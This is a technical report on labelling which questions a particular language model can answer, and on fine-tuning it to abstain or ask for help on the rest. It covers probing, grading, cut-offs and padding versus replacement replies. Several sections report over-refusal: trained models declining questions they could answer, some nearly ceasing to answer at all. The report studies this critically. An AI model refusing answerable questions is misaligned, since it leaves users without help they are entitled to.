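# Model-specific knowledge-boundary labels: teaching a language model when to ask for help

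## Why the labels have to depend on the model

Developers can train a language model to decline a question or ask for help when it would otherwise give a wrong answer. Each training example needs a model-specific knowledge-boundary label, which records whether this particular model can answer the question. A question that one model answers easily may be beyond another, so developers get the labels by putting the training questions to the model itself and grading its answers. Nearly all the published experiments use short factual questions and open models (ones that anyone can download) with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

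### What a model has in its parameters

A language model's training begins with pre-training, in which a program runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word or piece of a word a little better. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with several more questions instead of an answer, because ordinary text contains both kinds of continuation, as Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

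Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect questions and instructions, pair each with the reply they want, and continue the next-word training on this much smaller collection. After that, the model responds to a question by answering it.

Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its parameters, without looking anything up. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) describe it as what the model robustly learned in pre-training, which is always less than everything there is to know. They consider fine-tuning a poor way to add to it, because a model needs a lot of exposure to learn a new fact reliably and the fine-tuning dataset is small. Many requests, such as summarizing a supplied article or making up a story, use little of this knowledge. The labels matter for questions that the model has to answer from its parameters.

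### One question, two models

Suppose model A's pre-training text included hundreds of articles about the film *Solo*, while model B's text predates the film's announcement. A developer then fine-tunes both models on the same example, the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" followed by the answer *Solo*.

In both cases, training makes the reply *Solo* more likely. Model A already links the film to its title, so training mostly reinforces the behaviour of stating a stored fact when asked. Model B has no such link, and Goldberg sees two possible outcomes. It may simply memorise this pair, which does no harm but little good. Or it may generalise from the example, but the only behaviour it can generalise is answering film questions with something that sounds like a film title. It will then fluently make up an answer when a user asks about another film missing from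 its pre-training text.

Suppose instead that the person writing the training replies has never heard of the film and writes "I don't know". That is a good target for model B. For model A it is the opposite mistake, because it trains A to withhold an answer it could have given. The same thing happens if the developer copies "I don't know" from a third model whose gaps differ from A's. The wording of the question and reply doesn't show which target is right, so someone has to check what A and B actually produce.

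Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much worse a model does when it is fine-tuned on another model's labels. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, to each question in TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. For every other question, the training reply was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They then repeated the labelling with two other models of the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, and fine-tuned Llama on those labels instead. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all the test questions.

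| Model that supplied the labels | Right answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

By the ten-out-of-ten standard, Llama knew about 45% of the test questions before it was trained on any labels. After training on the Baichuan labels, it refused roughly four in five of the questions it could have answered. Even with its own labels, it refused more than two in five. Wrong answers fell along with right ones, so a developer who counted only errors would have picked the Baichuan labels as the best of the three.

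The experiment mixes two causes. The Mistral and Baichuan label sets contained a large number of "I don't know" replies, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to that. Some of the damage may therefore come from having too many refusals in the training data rather than from having them on the wrong questions. A comparison that held the proportion of refusals equal would separate the two. Cheng and colleagues' reason for using a model's own labels still seems sound. When the labels come from the model itself, the "answer" and "decline" examples differ in something in its parameters, and fine-tuning can pick up on that difference. With another model's labels, fine-tuning has to rely largely on surface features of the questions, such as their topic or phrasing.

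### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions deserve no straight answer from any model. A user may ask how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning what the dog weighs. That example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a test built from 20 datasets that measures whether models hold back when they should. They sort the occasions for holding back into six groups:

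- questions with no agreed answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's pre-training
- questions of personal opinion
- questions whose context lacks a needed detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

For most of these, a person can write the label once and use it for every model. The dog's weight is missing whichever model the user asks. The exception is the group about recent events, where the label depends on when a model's pre-training text ends. Even then, a developer can often choose the label by comparing that date with the date of the event, without testing the model.

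The Han Solo question, by contrast, has a good answer, but models differ in whether they produce it. In this report, an *unknown question* is one that a particular model fails on, whatever people or other models know. Only these questions need labels made by testing the model. A question with a false premise is *unanswerable*, whichever model is asked.

Training a model to express doubt about the questions it gets wrong can also make it refuse more of the questions that should be refused. In *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), models fine-tuned this way refused 87% to 99% of questions built on false premises, invented concepts and the like. The untuned models refused at most 28%, even when the prompt allowed them to refuse. This may be a useful side effect, but the figures cover only questions that call for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

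### From Schulman's talk to the first tuning papers

The argument about models A and B comes from a 2023 talk on truthfulness and reinforcement learning by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into words. If a training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what is in the graph. He used the Han Solo question to show that training on a correct answer that is missing from the graph teaches the model to make things up. The people who write the training replies usually don't know what is in the graph.

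Schulman expected the same trouble when developers train one model on another's output, as with Alpaca, a small open model fine-tuned on text from OpenAI's much larger ones. The small model would learn to follow instructions, but also to invent facts more often. Goldberg's essay, which restates the talk at greater length, adds that the small model may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the large model couldn't.

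One commenter on Goldberg's essay disputed this, pointing to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models with supervised fine-tuning made things up less than both the pre-trained models and those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only at the largest model size. A further objection was that fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, so it should store the new fact along with the new behaviour. It can, and Goldberg's account allows for memorising, but what matters is how often this happens with a fact the model sees once or twice. Later evidence mostly favours Schulman, including an experiment by Becker and colleagues that varied only the share of familiar facts in the training replies.

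Schulman proposed that developers include replies that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, so that the model can produce them. Because those examples don't settle *when* it should do so, he also proposed reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. Goldberg sketches a scoring rule that gives a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He warns that this is hard to tune and that a model may start declining to answer too often. He also says that developers who use only supervised fine-tuning can't avoid training the model on facts it lacks, because nobody knows what the model knows.

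The tuning papers that followed in late 2023 tried to reduce that ignorance by testing the model. Zhang and colleagues asked the model the training questions and marked the ones it got wrong. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Alignment for Honesty* and compared the problem with harmlessness. People can judge whether a reply is harmful, and their judgement applies to any model, but the boundary between known and unknown depends on how the particular model performs.

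Yang and colleagues also explain why they label questions rather than knowledge itself. Most developers don't disclose their pre-training data, and even a model that has fitted a fact perfectly may fail to produce it when asked about it from a different direction. An outsider can, however, observe whether the model's answers are right. So a model's *knowledge boundary* is the line between the questions it answers correctly and reliably, under stated test conditions, and those it doesn't. One of Yang and colleagues' methods counts a question as known if at least one answer in ten is right, while Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be right, and the same model has a very different boundary under the two rules.

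### Declining and asking

*Abstention* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". It does not include refusing a request because it is dangerous or against a company's policy. A *help request* is an action that seeks the missing knowledge from a tool, a stronger model or a person. Abstention and help requests are based on the same label because the reason for both is that the model would probably get the question wrong by itself.

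Abstaining and asking for help differ in what happens next. An abstention ends the exchange, and one stock sentence can serve as the training reply for every unknown question. A help request needs a recipient and a usable query, and the model then has to use the reply. It also takes time or money. A web search would be well worth it for model B on the Han Solo question, but no search will find the weight of the user's dog, so the model should ask the user. An "unknown" label records that the model fails on its own, but it doesn't show whether a helper would succeed.

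The early tuning papers trained models only to abstain or express doubt. Schulman had mentioned retrieval, where the model looks up and cites sources, as another part of the solution. But a model that searches only when it needs to still requires some signal of when to search.

### The procedure, step by step

1. The developer fixes the model, in exactly the version that will enter fine-tuning, and a collection of questions with an answer key. Unanswerable questions go into a separate pile with labels written by hand.

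2. The developer asks the model every question, usually several times with some randomness so that the answers can differ, and grades the answers. This is *probing*.

3. The grades become labels. *Correctness* is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are right. *Certainty* is how far the answers agree with one another, right or wrong. A model that replies "Rogue One" to the Han Solo question ten times out of ten has full certainty and zero correctness. Some label sets will contain a *static conflict*: two questions that are nearly identical, as the model represents them, with opposite labels.

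4. The developer writes the training replies. A known question gets a correct answer, often one of the model's own, and an unknown question gets an expression of ignorance or doubt, or else a help request. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which expressions of ignorance or doubt mark the failed questions is *refusal-aware instruction tuning*.

5. After fine-tuning, the developer tests the model on fresh questions, including plenty that the original could answer. Abstaining on those is *over-refusal*. In the extreme case, *blanket refusal*, the model abstains on most questions whatever it knows.

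6. The developer checks the labels again, because training changes what the model can answer. A label that no longer matches the current model is a *stale label*, and when training itself has turned a correct label into a wrong one, that is a *dynamic conflict*. The alternative to a fixed set is an *on-policy label*, which the developer computes during training from the current model's own sampled answers.

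## Testing which questions the model can answer

The wording of the prompt, the cut-off between known and unknown, and other choices made in probing can each change a question's label. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, probed one Google model on one collection of questions. The model knew 24%, 47% or 64% of them, depending on where one sets the cut-off in their results.

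### Questions and prompts

Developers mostly use trivia collections or questions built from databases, because the answers are short and easy to check. Cheng and colleagues used nine tenths of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions for training and the rest for choosing between saved versions of the model. Gekhman and colleagues used EntityQuestions, which is built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each Wikidata entry links a subject to an object through a relation, so the entry that places Paris in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France".

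The developer also has to probe the model on a separate set of test questions. Without labels for those questions, nobody could tell after fine-tuning whether a refusal was justified. The training and test sets shouldn't share questions or subjects. For *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) built training and test sets with no entities (such as people or places) in common, so that a model couldn't do well on the test by remembering facts from fine-tuning.

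A developer can ask a chat model each question directly. A model that has only been pre-trained may not respond with an answer, so the developer first shows it a few questions with their answers, called a few-shot prompt. Gekhman and colleagues put four such examples before every question, all from the same relation, so a question about where something is located followed four others of that kind. They drew ten different sets of four at random, because the choice of examples alone can change the answer. When they asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model answered Punta Gorda (correct) after some sets and Belmopan, the national capital, after others.

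### One answer or many

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *greedy decoding*, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. In *sampling*, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers can differ.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "Solo" a probability of 60% and "Rogue" 40% as the first word of its answer to the Han Solo question. Greedy decoding always produces "Solo". Sampling at temperature 1 produces it six times in ten, and sampling at temperature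 0.5 about seven times in ten. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so papers write greedy decoding as *T* = 0. Correctness scores measured at different temperatures therefore aren't comparable.

The protocol that takes the least compute collects one answer per question, as Zhang and colleagues did for R-Tuning. A greedy answer is the same whether the model gives it a probability of 95% or 51%, but sampling several answers shows the difference. Cheng and colleagues sampled their ten answers at temperature 1, choosing each token from the smallest set that held 90% of the probability. Gekhman and colleagues used both methods, taking one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 for each of their ten prompts, or 170 answers per question.

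Sampling ten answers to each of Cheng's 78,899 training questions produces about 789,000 answers, and Gekhman's protocol would require 13.4 million for the same set. Generating short answers at this scale is practical with a 7-billion-parameter model, but a much larger model needs more compute per answer, so its developer may have to use fewer samples or fewer questions.

### Grading the answers

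The strictest grader is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues could use it because their four examples led the model to give bare answers, and they found that it correlated strongly with a more lenient score based on shared words. Exact match works badly for a chat model. "The spin-off was *Solo: A Star Wars Story*" is a good reply to the Han Solo question, but it would be marked wrong if the reference answer were only "Solo".

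Cheng and colleagues instead checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the reply. They cite an earlier comparison in which this method agreed with human graders on about 90% of a sample of TriviaQA questions, and on a little over 80% of questions that people had typed into Google. The method would wrongly pass a reply that names both *Solo* and *Rogue One*, for example, and would fail one that gives a correct title missing from the answer key.

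A second language model can act as judge, grading each answer given the question and the reference answer. The judging prompt in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) includes instructions to ignore spelling errors, synonyms, abbreviations and hedges such as "it is possible that". In addition to "correct" and "incorrect", it has a grade for questions where the reference answer itself is wrong, an error that text matching can't catch. Judges make mistakes, and a model may favour answers from its own family. Asaria and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models, so they used a judge from a different family, Google's Gemma. Long answers take more work to grade because the grader has to check each claim separately.

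Grading errors matter most when the developer requires a perfect score. Suppose the model always answers a question correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers. If the errors were independent, the question would fail a ten-out-of-ten test 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In practice the model often repeats the same wording, and a grader that accepts it once will probably accept it every time, so the real figure should be between 3% and 26%.

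### Correctness, entropy and certainty

The developer now has *N* graded answers to each question. Correctness is the share that are right:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_j = a]$$

Here *a* is the reference answer, $\hat a_j$ is the model's *j*-th answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when the grader accepts that answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers the Han Solo question ten times, giving *Solo* six times, *Rogue One* three times and *Andor* once, its correctness is 0.6.

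Certainty needs no reference answer. One way to measure it is through entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out:

$$u = -\sum_{i} f_i \ln f_i$$

The sum runs over the different answers, and $f_i$ is the share of samples that gave answer *i*. For the split of six, three and one above, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. This measure wrongly treats "Solo" and "Solo: A Star Wars Story" as different answers unless someone groups them first.

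Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, avoid the problem by comparing meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Certainty is the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

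$$\text{certainty} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} \cos\big(E(\hat a_j), E(\hat a_k)\big)$$

*E* is the step that turns an answer into a vector. In the Han Solo example, 36 of the 90 ordered pairs consist of two identical answers, each with a cosine of 1. If two different film titles have a cosine of, say, 0.5, the certainty is (36 + 54 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.7. That seems high when four of the ten answers differ from the most common one, but any two Star Wars titles are somewhat similar, which raises the score. Certainty scores are therefore more useful for ranking questions of the same kind than as absolute measures.

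Multiple-choice questions need no sampling. The developer can read the model's probability for each option letter directly, and correctness is simply the probability of the right option. For certainty, Zhu and colleagues use negative entropy:

$$\text{certainty} = \sum_{o \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(o)\ln p(o)$$

Certainty runs from −1.39, when all four options are equally likely, to 0, when the model puts all the probability on one. A model that gives one option 70% and the others 10% each has a certainty of −0.94. (The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign, which contradicts the paper's stated range.)

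### The cut-off and the noise around it

The simplest rule labels a question known if the model's measured correctness reaches a threshold, and unknown otherwise. With a finite number of samples, measured correctness will differ from the model's true rate. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and the rule requires at least five right answers out of ten. About 17% of the time, the model will get four or fewer right by chance, and the question will be labeled unknown although the model is right more often than not. If the rule requires more than five right answers, the figure rises to 37%, because exactly five is a common result.

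The table gives the chance that a question receives a "known" label under four rules, if the samples are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

| How often the model is right | One sampled answer | At least 1 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 83% | 0.6% |
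| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

Labels are noisiest for questions whose true rate is close to the cut-off. Questions that the model gets right 90% of the time are almost always labelled known under the five-of-ten rule, but about two thirds of them are labelled unknown under the ten-of-ten rule. Taking more samples reduces the noise slowly. With 40 samples and a cut-off of one half, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time still gets the wrong label about 7% of the time.

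Multiple-choice questions add the problem of lucky guesses. If a question has four options and is asked once, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right, and the question will then be labeled "known". Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess about 150 correctly, so about 27% of its 550 "known" labels will be false. Repeated sampling doesn't necessarily fix this, since a model that favors option C will keep choosing it. Asking again with the options in a different order should expose more of the guesses.

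Gekhman and colleagues sort questions into four categories instead of using a single cutoff. Their scheme, SliCK, gives greedy answers more weight than sampled ones.

| Category | Greedy answers, ten prompts | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
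| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They count the first three categories as known, reasoning that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. That seems generous for WeaklyKnown. A model guessing at random among a hundred plausible answers has a 1% chance of being right on each try, and about an 80% chance of being right at least once in 160 samples. The Unknown category is more reliable, because a question is put there only after the model fails 170 times. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scheme, with 20 prompt variations.

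Cheng and colleagues varied the cut-off for a "known" label from one right answer in ten to all ten, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on each resulting set of labels. As the cut-off rose, more questions got an "unknown" label, and the trained model answered fewer questions correctly but correctly refused more. The sum of the two, which they call the truthful rate, went up. They conclude that a strict cut-off helps the model distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

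Part of the rise in the truthful rate under stricter cut-offs may come from how the rate is calculated. Refusing a question labelled "unknown" counts as truthful, and a stricter cut-off gives more questions that label. At ten out of ten, 55% of the test questions were unknown, so a model that refused every question would score 55%. The gain also looks modest where Cheng and colleagues give exact figures. In a version of the training that uses pairs of better and worse replies, the best truthful rate they found was 74.3% with a cut-off of one half and 77.9% with ten out of ten.

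The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Then answering scores better on average than declining only if the model is right more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the time. The cut-off should be 0.5 if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, and 0.9 if it loses nine times as much. The ten-of-ten rule therefore suits a product where errors are much worse than declining, but it would be too strict for a trivia game.

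Cheng and colleagues also tried a way to choose the cut-off after training. They combined the label sets from all ten cut-offs, added an eleventh set in which every reply was a refusal, and placed a line before each question that stated a confidence level from 0 to 1.0. A user can then make the model more cautious with a low level or bolder with a high one, without retraining. In their tests, this did about as well as training a separate model for each cut-off, and its truthful rate was consistently higher.

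### Leaving out the doubtful questions

Most of the noise affects questions near the cut-off, so a developer can also drop those questions. In one set of experiments, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) treats SliCK's HighlyKnown questions as known and its Unknown questions as unknown, and drops the two middle groups. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on Qwen3-8B, drawing ten answers per question and keeping only the questions with ten right answers or none. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing this filter.

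An and colleagues scored each trained model from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the questions it had known and abstained on the ones it hadn't. The model trained with the filter scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on the Google questions. A model trained on labels from a single pass, with no filter, scored 75.0 and 58.7. The gains are small, but the filter is easy to apply once the ten samples exist.

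Their own method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right, then keeps the quarter of questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. The best version scored 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 73.2 for training on the questions nearest the line. An and colleagues say the ten-or-nothing filter is inferior to this method. That is true of the version that reads the activations at the end of the question, but the version that reads them at the end of the answer scored 75.6, slightly below the ten-or-nothing filter.

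Dropping the questions in the middle also leaves the training set with no examples of how to handle questions the model gets right half the time, which users will still ask. Gekhman and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned models to answer questions, without any abstention. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got 40.5% of the test questions right, compared with 43.6% for one trained only on MaybeKnown facts. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown questions in the test.

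### The same question in other words

All these rules take the wording of the question as fixed, but a model can fail on a question it has just answered if someone rephrases it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, built a test from 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. They gave 16 models each one in its original form and then in versions with different wording, format, surrounding context or language. In one example, the answer to which network aired *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon (correct) to MTV.

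They then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form, and grouped them by how much the model's internal activations shifted between versions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the altered versions was 83.8% where the activations were stable and 66.3% where they weren't.

Ten samples from a single prompt can't show whether rewording a question changes the model's answer, because all ten share the same wording. Gekhman's ten prompts vary the examples but not the question. A developer who wants a "known" label to be accurate in practice should probably include different phrasings in the samples and ask the questions in the format users will use.

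### Labels without an answer key

Answer keys are hard to get outside trivia, so several methods try to derive the labels from the model's uncertainty alone. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method alongside their main one. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7, computed the entropy of the answers, and marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. In most of their tests, this did better than grading a single answer against the key. However, it always marks half the questions as uncertain, whether the model knows most of the answers or hardly any. It also still required an answer key, because the training replies contained the reference answers.

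Asaria and colleagues removed it from the training labels altogether. They took one greedy answer to each question and computed the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The answer has *m* tokens, and each term is the log probability the model gave to token $t_i$, given the question and the tokens before it. A score near zero means the model was confident at every step. The training reply was "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest scores and the model's own unchecked answer for the rest.

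The method depends on the score separating right answers from wrong ones. Asaria and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, so the score is informative but far from perfect.

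They used 700 training and 700 test questions, and compared the method with the same training on labels from an answer key. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold so that both models answered about the same share of questions. The table shows each model's error rate on the questions it chose to answer.

| Model | Before training | Labels from the key | Labels from own confidence | Share of questions answered (own confidence) |
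|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 |

The confidence intervals of the two methods overlap for every model. Asaria and colleagues describe this as a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equally good. They trained each model only once, and with 700 test questions they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

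The last column is more worrying. After training, Qwen3-4B answered 9% of the questions and got about four fifths of those right, so it correctly answered roughly 7% of all the questions. Before training, it was right on 34% if it attempted every question. The error rates are low partly because the models have almost stopped answering. This is also true of the models trained on labels from the key, which answered a similar share of the questions. Asaria and colleagues chose the threshold by matching the model trained on the key, so a developer without a key would have to guess the threshold.

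The signal also misses errors that the model makes with confidence. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions got a wrong answer with a score too high for the signal to flag. They must have used a more permissive threshold than the one in the table, since no model there answered more than 38% of the questions. The method does some harm on these questions because it uses the model's own wrong answer as the training reply, whereas an answer key would have caught the error.

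Another reason for caution is that these tests can be inconsistent. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including token probabilities, asking the model for a confidence score, asking it to check its own answer, and adding a "none of the above" option. It measured how similar the sets of "known" and "unknown" questions remained, on a scale from 0 to 1, after changes that shouldn't matter, such as typos, extra spaces or a new order for the options. With token probabilities on Mistral-7B, the score was 0.74 after adding extra spaces and 0.40 after shuffling the options. On one dataset, some pairs of methods gave the same result on only 7% of the questions. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, even at 70 billion parameters.

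Part of the problem came from the thresholds. Some methods set theirs automatically from graded questions, and the values ranged from 0.01, which accepts almost everything, to 0.98, which rejects almost everything. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the extreme values with 0.5, one method's consistency under shuffled options rose from 0.05 to 0.48. They also found that a standard accuracy score for abstention hardly changed even though the particular questions behind it changed a good deal, so a developer who looks only at the average won't notice. All their questions were multiple choice, and the results may differ for open answers.

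### Probing at Meta

Meta used a version of probing when it trained its Llama 3 models. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, state the principle that training after the pre-training stage should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Their procedure does without a ready-made answer key, because the questions come from the pre-training text itself:

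1. They take snippets of text from the pre-training data and prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about each one.
2. They sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
3. Llama 3 acts as judge and grades each answer for correctness, with the original snippet as the reference.
4. Llama 3 also grades how informative each answer is.
5. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training reply.

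The informativeness grade identifies the harmful answers. A vague reply to the Han Solo question may be useless, but it doesn't give the user a false title. The word "consistently" makes the rule cautious, since a question the model sometimes gets right doesn't receive a refusal. The rule is therefore close to SliCK's Unknown category and far from Cheng's ten-of-ten rule, under which a single wrong answer is enough for a refusal.

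Having Llama 3 grade its own answers looks riskier than using an outside judge, as Asaria and colleagues did. The snippet reduces the risk, because Llama 3 only has to compare each answer with the snippet. Every question concerns something that was in the pre-training data, so a failure means that the model didn't retain the fact or couldn't recall it. The probe doesn't cover facts that were never in the data, so the model has to learn to refuse questions about such facts by generalising from the questions it failed.

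## Turning the test results into training examples

After probing, the developer has to turn a set of questions with graded answers into questions with replies. The developer still has to decide what the replies should say, which questions to leave out and how many refusals to include, and these choices can matter as much as the labels. When An and colleagues varied only the share of questions they kept, between 6% and 75%, Qwen3-8B's score on TriviaQA ranged from 68.1 to 77.6 out of 100.

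### Keeping the answer or replacing it

For an unknown question, the developer can replace the right answer with a statement that the model doesn't know, or keep the answer and add that the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues call these forms *replacement* and *padding*. The Han Solo question would look like this in each form.

| Form | Reply if the model got it right in probing | Reply if the model got it wrong |
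|---|---|---|
| Padding | Solo. I am sure. | Solo. I am unsure. |
| Replacement | Solo. | I don't know. |

R-Tuning uses padding, which puts the same question between the answer and the remark about certainty in every training example: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" After training, the program gets an answer from the model, adds this question and the words "I am", and reads how the model continues. The confidence score combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure".

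Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ParaRel, which has short factual questions about things like a person's nationality, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions. They trained on questions from half of the topics and tested on both halves. They sorted each model's answers from most to least confident and computed average precision, which is high when the right answers come first. For example, a model with two right and two wrong answers scores 100 if the right ones rank first and second. If they rank first and last, it scores 75, the average of 100% (one right out of one) and 50% (two right out of four).

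The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the right answer to every question. In each cell, the score for ordinary fine-tuning comes first.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics in training | 92.9 → 93.2 | 93.3 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 68.4 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 74.6 | 64.1 → 77.3 |
| MMLU, topics in training | 24.2 → 25.0 | 58.2 → 59.1 | 51.9 → 68.9 |
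| MMLU, new topics | 26.1 → 24.8 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the large gains are all at 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method scales well. Part of the gap is there because the ordinary 13B model did worse than the 7B model in two of the four tests. They attribute this to badly calibrated confidence, but it could also be chance variation between training runs.

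Zhang and colleagues also asked an ordinary fine-tuned model each test question ten times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence score. Surprisingly, a model trained with padding on labels from answer agreement scored higher in all twelve cases, by up to 16 points, although it needs far fewer answers per question after training. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since ten samples allow only a few distinct levels of confidence and so leave many ties in the ranking.

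In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried replacement, using 16 different expressions of ignorance. They report the share of test questions the model answered and the share of those answers that were right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test questions it answered correctly.

| Model and test (topics in training) | Answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Ordinary fine-tuning, right of all |
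|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38% | 66.5% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24% | 43.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 9.6% | 46.4% | 4% | 33.3% |

Replacement made the answers the models gave more accurate, but they gave far fewer right answers in total. The 7B model refused nine in ten MMLU questions. On ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%, so the model could probably have learned, in the same round of training, to answer many of the questions that probing labelled unknown.

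On questions that nobody can answer, replacement produced refusals 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for padding. Zhang and colleagues still prefer padding. Replacement discards the right answers to all the failed questions, and because the model outputs either an answer or a refusal, a developer can't adjust the balance between them after training. With padding, the developer can still choose how confident the model must be before the user sees its answer.

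Padding trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, which Schulman had warned would teach it to make things up. The words "I am unsure" come after the answer, so the model still guesses. Without software to hide doubtful answers, the user will see a wrong film title followed by a disclaimer. Replacement is simpler to deploy, and An and colleagues use it even in the baseline they call R-Tuning.

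### Graded replies

Both forms turn ten graded answers into a yes or no, so a question that the model gets right half the time can get either label by luck. As an alternative, Yang and colleagues put several copies of each question in the training set and set the share with the reply "I don't know" according to how often the model got the question wrong. If the model got the Han Solo question right six times in ten, six copies have the reply *Solo* and four have "I don't know".

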